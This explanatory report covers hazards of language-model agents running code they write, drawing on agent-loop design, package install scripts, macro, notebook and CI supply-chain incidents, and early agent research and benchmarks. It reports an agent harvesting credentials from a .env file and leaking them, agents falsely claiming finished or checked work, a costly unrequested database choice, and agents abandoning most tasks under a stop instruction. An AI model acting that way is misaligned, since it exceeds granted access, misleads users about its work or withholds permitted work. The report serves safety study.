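# Hazards of running code that language-model agents write for themselves

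## How an agent comes to run code it has written

In this report, an agent is a large language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model specifies actions, and the program carries them out and returns the results to the model. Many of these actions are pieces of code. If a user wants to rename a thousand photographs or find out why a website has stopped loading, the model writes a command or short script and the program runs it, often on the user's own computer. Self-written code is any script, command or function that an agent writes during a task and then runs. It can delete files, install software from an unknown source, expose a password or run up a bill, even when no one intends harm.

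Earlier coding assistants only suggested code, which a programmer could accept or ignore. Agents can also run it, so a model's mistake can change code, settings or servers before a person has looked at it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) treat this move from suggestion to execution as the primary source of the risks they examine in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of accident reports from users of coding agents.

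### The loop, with one short script

A language model can only take in and produce text, so a surrounding program, called a harness, opens files and starts processes for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a list of tools, which are actions the model may request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as running `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no further request. A single instruction from the user could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

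The most important tool for this subject is the shell, which runs a line of text as a command on the computer. A command can start a program, so a model with a shell can do almost anything it can express in code.

Suppose a user has a file named `expenses.csv` and asks for the total of its "amount" column. The model requests the first two lines of the file, sees the column headings and one row, and writes this:

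```python
import csv

total = 0
with open("expenses.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += float(row["amount"])
print(total)
```

The program hands the text to Python, which runs it. The file has three rows, with amounts of 40.00, 15.50 and 1,200.00. Python cannot convert the last one to a number because of the comma, so the run stops with an error message. The program sends that message back to the model, as it would any other output. The model writes a second version that removes commas before converting, and Python prints 1255.5. The model's final message to the user gives the total expenses as 1,255.50, and a user who reads only that message does not see either script.

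The model receives only the text that the program returned. If the second version had instead skipped any row that Python failed to convert, it would have printed 55.5 without an error, and nothing in the prompt would have shown that the figure was wrong.

Text can also drop out of the prompt. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so on long tasks both Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replace the earlier conversation with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost when this happens. If a user writes "leave the original files alone" at the start of a task, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt an hour later, when the model writes a script that moves files.

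### What the script can reach

The expense script needs to read one file, but the operating system determines what it can do mainly from the account it runs under. A program that the user starts runs as the user, and so, by default, does every process that program starts, regardless of who wrote the code. Unless someone has set up isolation (limits on which files, networks and credentials the code can reach), eight lines of Python can do roughly whatever the user can. Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

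On an ordinary developer's laptop, an agent's script can reach the home directory, which holds documents, photographs, other projects and the key files that open remote servers. It can send data to any machine that the laptop can contact, inside the company or outside. It also receives environment variables, which are named values that a process gets from whatever started it, and developers often use them to hold passwords and access keys. Command-line programs for cloud providers, databases and code-hosting sites commonly save the user's login, so a script that calls one of them acts under the user's name.

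Inherited authority is the set of permissions that code has only because the account or process running it has them. For example, a script for adding up expenses can delete photographs if the account running it can, even though nobody decided that the script should have that permission.

In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent used this kind of authority. A developer asked it to find out why a web service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, extracted secrets from a file it could read, `.env.server`, and put them into a request. This left production secrets in the logs of an outside service.

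The tools within one agent can differ in what they let code access. Codex runs code in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

A side effect is a change that code makes to files, services or other systems beyond returning a result. The expense script has no side effects because it only reads, adds and prints. The model could instead have repaired the problem by removing the commas from `expenses.csv` and saving the file. That would have been a side effect, and an accounting program that expects the old format might then have failed on the file the next morning. Side effects are often the purpose of the work, since a user who asks for a bug to be fixed wants files to change. Problems come from changes that the user did not ask for and may not know about.

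The harm an error can do depends on its blast radius, which is everything it can damage given what the code can reach. For example, the script might keep working copies in a temporary folder and delete the folder when it finishes, but a mistake in the code might make the folder's path point one level too high. On a machine that holds nothing except a copy of the expense file, only that copy would be lost. Under the user's account, the same error would also delete whatever else is in the folder above, and if a storage service syncs that folder with a server, the deletion may spread there too. Because the blast radius depends on what the code can reach, one can estimate it before anything goes wrong, without guessing which mistake the model will make.

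### Code for one task and code that stays

Agents run much of the code they write only once. For example, a script that adds up expenses is no longer needed after it produces the total.

Some agents save code they have written as stored functions, which they call again in later tasks. Research papers usually call these tools or skills. For example, if the user wants the same total every month, an agent might save the working version as a function, `column_total(file, column)`, with a one-line description, and call that instead of writing a new script. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of such functions that changes as the agent creates, selects, refines and reuses them. The paper distinguishes these functions from notes that an agent may also keep about past tasks. A stored function runs as it is, while a note only has an effect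 through what the model writes after reading it.

The code also lasts longer than the conversation in which its assumptions made sense. Each new Claude Code session starts without the history of earlier ones, although saved notes and project instructions carry over. Suppose an agent wrote a function that removes commas from amounts, which was the right repair for a file containing "1,200.00". Next month a Berlin office sends a file with the same amount in German style, "1.200,00". Removing the comma leaves 1.20000, so the function adds 1.2 to the total instead of 1,200. Python raises no error because 1.2 is a valid number.

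### Packages, and why installing one can run its code

If the expenses had come as an Excel workbook, the model would probably have used a package, which is code that someone else wrote and published for reuse. An installer fetches packages by name from a package registry. npm describes its public registry as a database of JavaScript packages, each made up of software and metadata. PyPI is the equivalent for Python. In some registries, a person reviews a package before it becomes available, but the npm registry and PyPI do not require this. *Categorizing package registries* (2025) explains that anyone can publish a package in an unreviewed registry by creating an account and running a publish command.

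An agent with a shell can install a package with one line, such as `pip install openpyxl`. This can run code as well as copy files. *Secure installs*, a page in the documentation for pip, the standard Python installer, states that installing by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

Installing a package can run code because many packages need building. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, when pip fetches a package as source code, it delegates the build to a "build backend", a program that the package names in its configuration. Older projects do the same work in a file called `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program. Either way, code that the package's author chose runs on the user's machine, with the user's permissions, before anyone has used the package. The build runs in what pip calls an isolated environment, a temporary directory that keeps build tools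 apart from the user's other packages but does not stop the code from reading the home directory.

A package may also come ready-built, as a zip file called a wheel. Scikit-build-core's *Build procedure* confirms that installing a wheel only unpacks it and executes nothing. A user can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents a package from running code during installation but not later. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* counts four occasions on which a package can run code: at installation, whenever a script imports the package, and twice each time Python starts. The start-up routes use special files that a package can place among the installed ones, and Python executes them even in scripts that don't use the package. In March 2026 a malicious release of litellm, a Python package, used one of these files to send cloud credentials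 to an attacker's server. Python's developers have agreed to retire the mechanism it used, but versions before 3.18 will still support it in some form.

JavaScript had a more direct route, because npm, the installer that shares the registry's name, automatically ran any scripts that a package declared for installation, including those of dependencies the user had never heard of. Version 12, announced in July 2026 in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the user allows them. This is an improvement for agents, which install packages quickly and without much thought about where they come from. But the user allows the scripts with a command, which an agent with an unrestricted shell can also run. The new default also applies only to installation, so a package's code still runs when a program loads it.

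### Accident, exploited accident, misuse

Suppose the model gets the name of the Excel package wrong. If no package of that name exists, the installation fails and the agent tries something else, so the accident does little harm. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to produce this wrong name, and has registered a package under it with harmful code inside, the same mistake runs the attacker's code under the user's account. This is still an accident, but an attacker has exploited it. In deliberate misuse, a person sets out to do harm with an agent, for example by asking it for malicious software or by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read. This report covers accidents, including those that attackers exploit, but not deliberate misuse.

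Al Hasan and Biswas draw a similar boundary. They study unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use, and leave aside cases in which someone coaxes an agent into bad behaviour. From 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub for 13 model and coding-tool projects, they confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Serious accidents therefore happen in everyday work, to people who wanted a bug fixed or a server configured. The frequency of these accidents is unknown, because people file reports when something has gone visibly wrong and nobody counts the tasks that went well. The reports also come disproportionately from users of a few popular tools, above all Claude Code. Some of the incidents, such as false claims of finished work, don't involve self-written code. The source of the fault is often unclear. The researchers examined 15 incidents for it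 and attributed nine to the model and six to the program around it, but they call that result preliminary.

### Three questions for any case

What the code could reach depends on the account it runs under, the saved logins, the network and any isolation in place. The task is a poor guide to this, as the expense script shows.

Code and its effects can last for different lengths of time. A script that runs for a second can permanently overwrite a file, while a stored function or an installed package may keep acting until somebody removes it. Effects also differ in whether anyone can reverse them. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic states that it cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases.

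A wrong total of 55.50 is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like any other total. The agent's closing message is weak evidence that the code worked, since 86 of the 547 incidents involved an unsupported claim to have done or checked something. Sometimes people notice an error only when the bill arrives. In another case from the same collection, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

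## Lessons from macros, notebooks and build servers, 1995 to 2026

Long before agents existed, computers ran code that their users had not read. Office documents carry small programs, analysts open notebooks that strangers wrote, and build servers run code that outside contributors submit. The people who maintained these systems learned over many years which precautions worked, mostly after something went wrong.

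### Macros and the mark on a downloaded file

A macro is a small program inside a document. For example, a macro can unmerge every merged cell in a spreadsheet with one click (IT Brew, 2022). Macros written in VBA, Microsoft Office's macro language, can also delete files and start other programs. A macro runs with the permissions of whoever opened the document.

The viruses that spread through Word documents from 1995, and soon through Excel workbooks, needed very little help from the user. Vumetric's *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (2022) describes one trigger, a macro with the same name as an Office menu option, which Office ran whenever the user clicked that option. Someone trying to save a document could run a stranger's code. That code could copy itself into the template that Word uses for new documents, and from there into the user's other files.

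For many years Microsoft dealt with this by having Office open documents with macros switched off and show a button to enable them. The button looked the same on a payroll spreadsheet and on malware, so the user had to judge mostly by the document itself, which an attacker could have written. The malware Emotet spread this way. As Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* recounts, the victim opened a Word file and agreed to enable macros, which let the hidden code install Emotet. Administrators could block all macros in files from outside their network, but Sophos pointed out that this setting was off by default.

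Two figures quoted by IT Brew, from just before Microsoft changed its policy, show plainly that the prompts had not stopped attacks through macros. Expel, a security company, found that 82% of the pre-ransomware incidents in its report for the first quarter of 2022 began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Netskope, another security company, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it had blocked. Neither figure gives the share of all attacks that used macros, because both companies count what reached their own customers and Expel's figure includes JavaScript files, which don't involve macros.

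In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It paused the change and then, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*, resumed it on July 27. The block covers Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a banner with a "Learn More" button but no button to enable the macro. Users can still run the macro, but only after saving the file and removing the mark that identifies it as coming from the internet.

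Windows adds an attribute called the Mark of the Web to files from untrusted locations and stores it next to the file's contents. Office checks for the mark before allowing a macro to run, so it does not need to analyze the macro's code. A workbook that an accountant wrote on her own computer has no mark, so its macros keep working, which is probably why Microsoft could adopt such a blunt default. The block fails if the mark is missing. TechRadar's *Microsoft Office is now blocking macros by default* notes that the block applies only on Windows and relies on NTFS, the Windows file system, to recognize a downloaded file. If a user copies the file to a memory stick whose format does not support the mark, the copy loses it.

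### Notebooks, trusted output and hidden state

A Jupyter notebook is a document made up of text cells and code cells, with the results of each code cell saved beneath it. Opening a notebook does not run its code cells, but the saved results can contain JavaScript, which a web browser would normally run as soon as it displayed the page.

Jupyter uses a signature to decide whether to display a notebook's output in full. When a user has run the cells and saves the notebook, Jupyter computes the signature from the notebook's contents and a secret key on that user's machine. It computes the signature again when the user next opens the file, and displays the full output if the two match. If someone else made the notebook or has since changed it, the signatures don't match, and Jupyter holds back the active parts until the user runs the cells or explicitly trusts the file. A match means only that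 the output came from this user's own session, so the code may still be wrong or harmful.

Notebooks also have a hazard that involves no attacker. The code runs in a process, the kernel, which keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts it, and the user can run the cells in any order and as often as they like. Suppose a notebook has three cells:

```python
amount = 100.0          # cell 1
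amount = amount * 0.9   # cell 2: convert to euros
print(amount)           # cell 3
```

The notebook prints 90.0 when its cells are run from top to bottom. If the user runs the second cell twice, perhaps after correcting a typing error in the comment, it prints 81.0. The saved notebook then shows three correct lines of code above a wrong number. The extra conversion happened in the kernel's memory, and its only trace is a gap in the counters that Jupyter prints beside the cells. Programmers call this hidden state. Deleting a cell has a similar effect, because its variables stay in memory and later cells keep using them until the kernel restarts.

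*A Large-Scale Study About Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, examined how common such problems are. They collected public notebooks from GitHub, tried to rerun the Python ones and compared the new results with the saved ones. Most of the notebooks stopped with an error, and only a small fraction gave the same results. Samuel and Mietchen later ran a similar test on notebooks that accompany biomedical papers, and the success rate was again low. Hidden state explains only some of these failures. Many notebooks failed because a package or a data file was missing, which doesn't mean that the original result was wrong. But the studies do show that a saved result is poor evidence that the code above it produces that result.

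The remedy is to restart the kernel and run every cell from the top before relying on the notebook. Agents that keep a Python session open between steps need the same precaution, because a variable may hold a value from an attempt the model has since abandoned.

### Build servers and code from strangers

A build server takes each change a programmer submits, builds the software on a separate machine and runs the tests. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a file called a workflow lists the steps, and a machine called a runner carries them out. A step can use an "action", a ready-made component that someone else published. Some steps need secrets, such as the password for publishing a package, which GitHub stores and supplies to the workflow.

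Open-source projects accept changes from people they do not know. A contributor edits a copy of the project, called a fork, and opens a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the edits. The build server usually tests the changes before a maintainer has read them, so it runs a stranger's code. GitHub therefore withholds the project's secrets, such as publishing passwords, from ordinary workflow runs triggered by a fork's pull request.

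The `pull_request_target` trigger is an exception. A workflow with this trigger runs in the security context of the main project and can read its secrets. This is useful for chores such as labelling pull requests, but if the workflow also runs code from the fork, the stranger's code can read the secrets too. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and both attacks described below began with one.

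A build job could leave behind an altered compiler or a background process that interferes with the next job, so GitHub gives each job on the runners it hosts a new virtual machine and destroys it afterwards. Organizations that supply their own runners have to arrange this themselves. To save time, many projects cache downloaded packages for later jobs, and these packages remain after the machine is destroyed.

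The last precaution is to replace stored secrets with short-lived credentials. A stored password or access token works for anyone who copies it until somebody revokes it. GitHub therefore gives each job its own token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which expires when the job ends. For outside services, a job can use the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard to get a short-lived signed statement identifying its project and workflow, then exchange that statement for a temporary credential. npm's version, trusted publishing, lets a project publish packages without storing an npm password.

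### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

The GitHub action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files a pull request has changed. In March 2025 an attacker altered it to print the secrets of any project that used it. The attacker reached it through a series of other projects. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, traces that series back to a single stored token.

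On November 28, 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java code, put a personal access token into a workflow while having technical trouble with it. Anyone who holds such a token can act with its owner's authority in every project it covers. On December 6, an attacker opened a pull request against the project. The workflow used `pull_request_target` and ran a file that the attacker had changed, which let the attacker get the token.

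Nothing visible happened for 95 days, until the attacker used the token on March 11, 2025 to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs project. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch with a malicious workflow and deleted the branch within a second, but the workflow had already started, and it collected all the project's secrets. One was the personal token of a second maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog. The attacker could use that token to change `reviewdog/action-setup`, an action that a workflow in tj-actions used indirectly. When that workflow ran, it leaked a third token, which could write to `tj-actions/changed-files`.

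The attacker first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and on March 14 obtained a token that could write to one of its public projects. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack did no damage. The wider attack followed less than two hours later. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) puts it at 16:57:45 UTC. The attacker used version tags, which are labels, such as `v35`, that point to a particular state of the code. Anyone who can write to a project can move its tags, and the attacker moved all 361 to the malicious code. Workflows that had used the same version tag for years now ran that code, even though nobody had edited them.

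The new code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log, which anyone could read in public projects. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build servers, noticed the compromise when a job contacted an unexpected address, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025). In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told affected organizations to treat every exposed secret as compromised and replace it.

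More than 23,000 repositories used the action, and SecurityWeek reported that roughly 160,000 projects depended on it directly or indirectly. The security company Endor Labs examined 5,416 repositories that referred to the action and found that 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and only 218 leaked secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Some of the others had run it before the attacker moved the tags, and some had specified the action by its commit hash, which identifies an exact version of the code and can't be reassigned to another.

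Most of the leaked secrets were GitHub's short-lived tokens. Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who explained that an attacker would have had to use such a token while the workflow was still running and said he had not seen anyone do so. A smaller number of projects leaked credentials for DockerHub, npm and Amazon's cloud, which last longer. Unlike the short-lived tokens, the SpotBugs token from the start of the attack still worked more than three months after it was stolen.

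### Valid provenance on malicious packages, May 2026

After attacks of this kind, many projects began to publish their packages with provenance, a signed statement of the build server, source code and workflow that produced the package. Provenance helps against impostors, because someone who registers a lookalike package cannot produce a statement that names the real project. But in May 2026 an attacker published malicious packages with valid provenance.

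The packages belonged to TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) gives the primary account. On May 11, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attacker had not stolen an npm password, and TanStack had none to steal, because it used trusted publishing. The attack had three steps, which SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, sets out in detail:

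1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork. One of TanStack's workflows used `pull_request_target` and ran the fork's code inside the main project.
2. That code planted altered files in the project's package cache, under the label that the release workflow would later look for.
3. The release workflow started on a new machine and loaded the cache. The attacker's code then read the job's OIDC token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

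The attacker copied the code for reading the memory word for word from the tj-actions attack. TanStack had followed much of the advice from that attack by using disposable machines and storing no publishing token. The attacker used the cache to get around the disposable machines. Not storing a token did not help because the attacker was already on the machine when GitHub issued a temporary one, and needed it for only a few minutes.

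The malicious versions listed an extra, optional package that pointed to code in the attacker's fork. When a user installed one of these versions, npm fetched that code and ran an installation script, which started the main payload and then deliberately failed. npm ignores the failure of an optional package and discards it, so no trace of it remained among the installed packages. The payload collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys, which give access to remote servers. It also looked up which packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same code inside, which made it a worm. Within 48 hours it had spread to 403 malicious versions of 172 packages, according to a count by the security company Mend, reported by VentureBeat.

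VentureBeat also wrote that every malicious version had a valid provenance statement at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA accepts that the signatures were genuine but says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, where a hosted service builds the package and signs the statement. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with a cache that another build uses, and that the build's own steps cannot access the signing credentials. In SLSA's view, a platform that met those requirements would have stopped this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the attack did depend on a shared cache and a readable token.

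The provenance statements correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the malicious packages. SLSA acknowledges that even at Level 3, provenance records how a package was built, and the user still has to judge whether the source code and build steps were any good. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure" because TanStack's own tests had caught a problem, but the packages were already on npm by then. Ordinary provenance checks do not look at that warning sign.

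Grafana Labs was among the victims, and its case shows why a company needs to find every leaked credential. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code first ran on the company's runners at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first packages appeared. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one. Three days later an attacker used it to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana did not pay. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered its code or reached customers' production systems. It has since introduced a broker that issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

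### Testing the rules on agents

The history of macros suggests that code from outside should be blocked by default, without leaving each case to a click. This works for the packages and scripts that an agent downloads, because a program can check their origin. Code that the agent writes itself is created on the user's machine, so a check like Office's would put it in the same class as the accountant's own workbook. The model may have taken a command from a web page it read a minute earlier, but nothing would mark the script as coming from that page. The harness can identify which commands came from the model and could treat all of them as foreign, but this would cover nearly everything the agent does, including the work that the user asked for. Microsoft could block a whole class of macros because most people never needed a macro from the internet. Asking the user about every command would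 bring back the "enable content" button, and a later section covers how agent users respond to such prompts.

Notebook users learned to rerun code from a clean start before trusting its result. An agent can easily do the same, which helps reveal when a result depends on hidden state but doesn't catch mistakes in the code itself. The expense script that skipped the row with a comma would print 55.5 on every clean run. Rerunning a script also carries a risk that most notebook users rarely face, since it may send the same emails again or delete a second batch of files.

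Build servers withhold secrets from code that no trusted person has accepted. This works because a stranger's code stays in a fork, separate from the project, until a maintainer reads and merges it. An agent on a laptop has no such separation or review. It runs a script seconds after writing it, under the user's own account, where the script can read the kinds of SSH keys and saved tokens that the TanStack payload searched for. Before the rule can apply, someone has to separate the agent from the user's secrets, for example by giving it its own account with no secrets in it.

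Discarding the machine after each job transfers better to agents. An agent can work on a temporary machine, where a mistaken deletion destroys only what was on it. But the user needs the results, so some output has to leave the machine. Anything the agent keeps for next time, such as stored functions or installed packages, can also carry a problem into later jobs, as TanStack's cache did. A disposable machine also doesn't protect a remote database that the script can log in to.

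Short-lived tokens did the most to limit the damage in March 2025, and they will help agent users in the same way when a credential ends up in a log. They protect much less against accidents, because an agent makes its mistakes during the task, while the token is valid, whereas a thief may come back to a token months later. The damage an accident can do depends on how much the token permits. The token in the Coinbase workflow, for example, could write to everything in the repository for as long as the job ran. An agent that needs to read one table should have a token that can read only that table, which would be safer than full access that expires in an hour.

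Agent logs are similar to provenance records. They can show that the model wrote a command, and when and under which account the harness ran it. That record is valuable after an accident, but it doesn't show that the command was safe, just as TanStack's signatures didn't show that its packages were safe. Logging a script accurately also doesn't stop it from deleting the wrong folder.

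## The first agents that ran and kept their own code, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, ordinary users gained access to programs in which a language model runs the code it has written. OpenAI ran that code on a remote machine, while several open-source projects ran it on the user's own computer. That year, researchers also built agents that saved functions for later tasks, and others began to test how much damage agents could do.

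### A remote machine or the user's own

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023 and released it to ChatGPT's paying subscribers that July. Users uploaded a file and asked a question about it, and the model wrote Python that ran on a machine hosted by OpenAI. The machine had no internet access, came with a fixed set of packages and lost its files when the session ended. A mistaken deletion could therefore destroy the uploaded copy but not the original. If the model tried to install a package whose name it had invented, the installation failed because the machine could not reach a package registry. These limits applied to any code the model wrote, but they did not prevent wrong results.

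Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, ran on the user's own computer. It broke a goal into smaller ones and worked through them in a loop, and it could browse the web, write files and, if the user enabled it, run shell commands. By default it asked for approval before each action, but a "continuous mode" skipped this step. Open Interpreter, which Killian Lucas released later that year, was a local alternative to Code Interpreter. It also asked before running code unless the user turned this off. Its main attraction was that it didn't have Code Interpreter's restrictions, so its scripts, including faulty ones, could go online, install any package and work on files of any size.

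Both designs are still in use. OpenAI offers Codex both as a cloud service on remote machines and as the command-line program described earlier. Auto-GPT has since become a platform for assembling automated workflows. The local design has lasted because programmers want an agent to work with the files, packages and logins they already have, although access to these also increases the damage the agent could do.

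### Passing model output to exec and eval

Some early software gave the model's code even less separation, running it inside the application that requested it. Python's built-in `eval` function computes a single expression supplied as text, such as `40 + 15.5`, and `exec` runs whole programs. Language models were bad at arithmetic but good at writing it as Python, so developers of agent frameworks (libraries for building applications on language models) passed the model's text straight to these functions. LangChain, a popular framework, had a component that answered maths questions this way.

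If a shop adds such a calculator to its website's chat window, the model's code runs inside the web server's process with the server's permissions, which may include access to the customer database. A visitor who can influence what the model writes can therefore run code on the shop's server. Security researchers treat this as a serious flaw in any program, and in April 2023 LangChain's maths component received an entry, CVE-2023-29374, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reports on other frameworks, including LlamaIndex and PandasAI, followed that year. These reports concern attackers, but code running inside the server can also do harm by accident. An endless loop, for example, could stop the whole website.

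One early fix was to search the model's code for forbidden words, such as the names of functions that start other programs, and refuse to run it if any appeared. LangChain added such a filter to a second component in 2023, and a new report later that year described a way around it. An attacker can get past any filter like this by finding one route its maintainers did not foresee. A Python program can build a function's name while it runs, so its text does not show everything it will call. The filter also has to allow the packages that the task needs, and many of these can change files or start programs themselves.

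Ordinary code can also destroy data by accident. `open("expenses.csv", "w")` is the normal way to start writing a file in Python, and it immediately empties any existing file of that name. A filter that banned it would also stop the agent from saving its results. Filters can catch some common mistakes, but a security boundary has to be outside the language, where the operating system or a separate machine limits which files the code can change, however the code is written. LangChain has since moved components that run generated code into a separate, experimental package.

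### Three ways to write and check a function

In May 2023, three papers described agents that wrote functions. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining wood, and writes a JavaScript function for it. The program runs the function in the game and returns any errors and messages to GPT-4, which revises the code. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, judges whether the task has succeeded. If it has, Voyager stores the function in a "skill library" with a short description. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. For each new task, the program adds the five stored functions that seem most relevant to the prompt, so new functions can call old ones.

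Without the critic, the number of different items the agent collected fell by 73%. But the critic's prompt covered only the task, and included the line "Exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". In one example in the prompt, the task is to mine three logs, and ending up with four counts as a success. After the run, the critic receives the player's belongings, health, position and nearby blocks. Wang and colleagues left out nearby creatures because these don't help show whether the task is complete. A function that fetched wood and killed a tame animal on the way would therefore probably pass. This hardly matters in Minecraft, where the program revives a dead character with its belongings intact. The researchers note that physical robots would need additional safety constraints.

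A function that works once may also fail under other conditions. Voyager prompted GPT-4 to write reusable functions and to check for required items before using them. But one stored function, which fills a bucket with water, doesn't check that the player has a bucket.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a method for reducing the cost of using a powerful model. GPT-4 uses three solved examples of one type of problem, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, to write a Python function for that type. It then turns three more examples into tests. If a test fails, GPT-4 corrects the test's call to the function but not the function, and the procedure stops after too many failures. LATM stores the functions that pass, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 calls them for further problems of the same type. In the experiments, each function was used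 on 240 new problems after those three tests.

In *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote a function for each maths or table question, then code that called it. If Python reported an error, ChatGPT revised the code. Otherwise the program accepted the printed answer. On unusual problems that the researchers assembled, 98.7% of attempts produced a valid answer but only 63.8% produced the correct one, so about a third finished normally with a wrong answer.

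CREATOR did not keep a lasting library. In a separate experiment, the researchers reused functions across groups of three related questions, and accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%. But they had selected functions that were already correct, which an agent working alone can't do reliably.

| System | What the functions were for | Check before accepting the code | Stored for reuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
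| Voyager | Tasks in Minecraft | Second GPT-4 judged whether the task succeeded | Yes |
| LATM | Types of reasoning problem | Tests made from three solved examples | Yes |
| CREATOR | Individual maths and table questions | Python reported no error | No |

None of these checks tested for side effects. This was reasonable for LATM and CREATOR, because a function that sorts words or solves an equation doesn't need to change any files. On a user's laptop, though, the same checks would accept a function that returned the right total and overwrote the expense file. To catch this, the harness would have to compare the files before and after the run and distinguish the changes the user wanted from those they didn't.

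*VoyagerVision* (2025) adds visual information to Voyager and keeps its critic and skill library. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that write functions and reuse them in later tasks, and found flaws that a later section describes. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still used Voyager and CREATOR as examples of tool-creating agents, although they classed CREATOR as keeping its changes between sessions, which its original design did not do. They also note that functions an agent writes for itself "inherit no external audit trail", unlike software that other people have had a chance to inspect.

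### ToolEmu: harmless requests and imaginary tools

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, tests agents without giving them access to real services or devices. When an agent sends a request to a bank or a smart lock, a language model writes the reply that the real one might have given. This model can also make harm more likely by inventing circumstances in which a careless action would cause it. The 144 test cases cover 36 sets of tools and nine types of risk.

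A harmless request can leave out something important. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery. If the agent guesses which Alice Smith the user means, it may let the wrong person in.

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the ToolEmu cases on 12 models, and another model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With ordinary instructions, 10 of the 12 scored below 1 for safety, and GPT-5 did best, at 1.78. When the researchers told the agents to stop whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information, the average safety score rose by 0.40, and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. The explicit instruction seems to matter, because telling agents only that they were allowed to stop raised the average by just 0.17.

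The improvement came partly from agents stopping before they finished. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped in 72% of the cases, yet its helpfulness score hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues think agents mostly stopped on tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That may be true of cases designed to contain a trap, but most users would not keep an agent that abandoned nearly three-quarters of their ordinary work. The scores also depend on ratings by Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 models tested.

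ToolEmu is only indirect evidence about self-written code. Many of its cases involve services such as Venmo, which the agent uses by sending requests rather than writing scripts. A simulated computer also contains only what the model describes, whereas a script on a real computer can affect a file that nobody anticipated.

### RedCode: real machines and dangerous requests

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised similar objections to simulated tools and to using models as judges. They ran agents in Docker containers, which give each test its own files and processes, and wrote scripts to check what had happened. In one test, they asked the agent to delete `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists the accounts on a Linux machine. After the agent finished, a script checked whether the file was still in the container.

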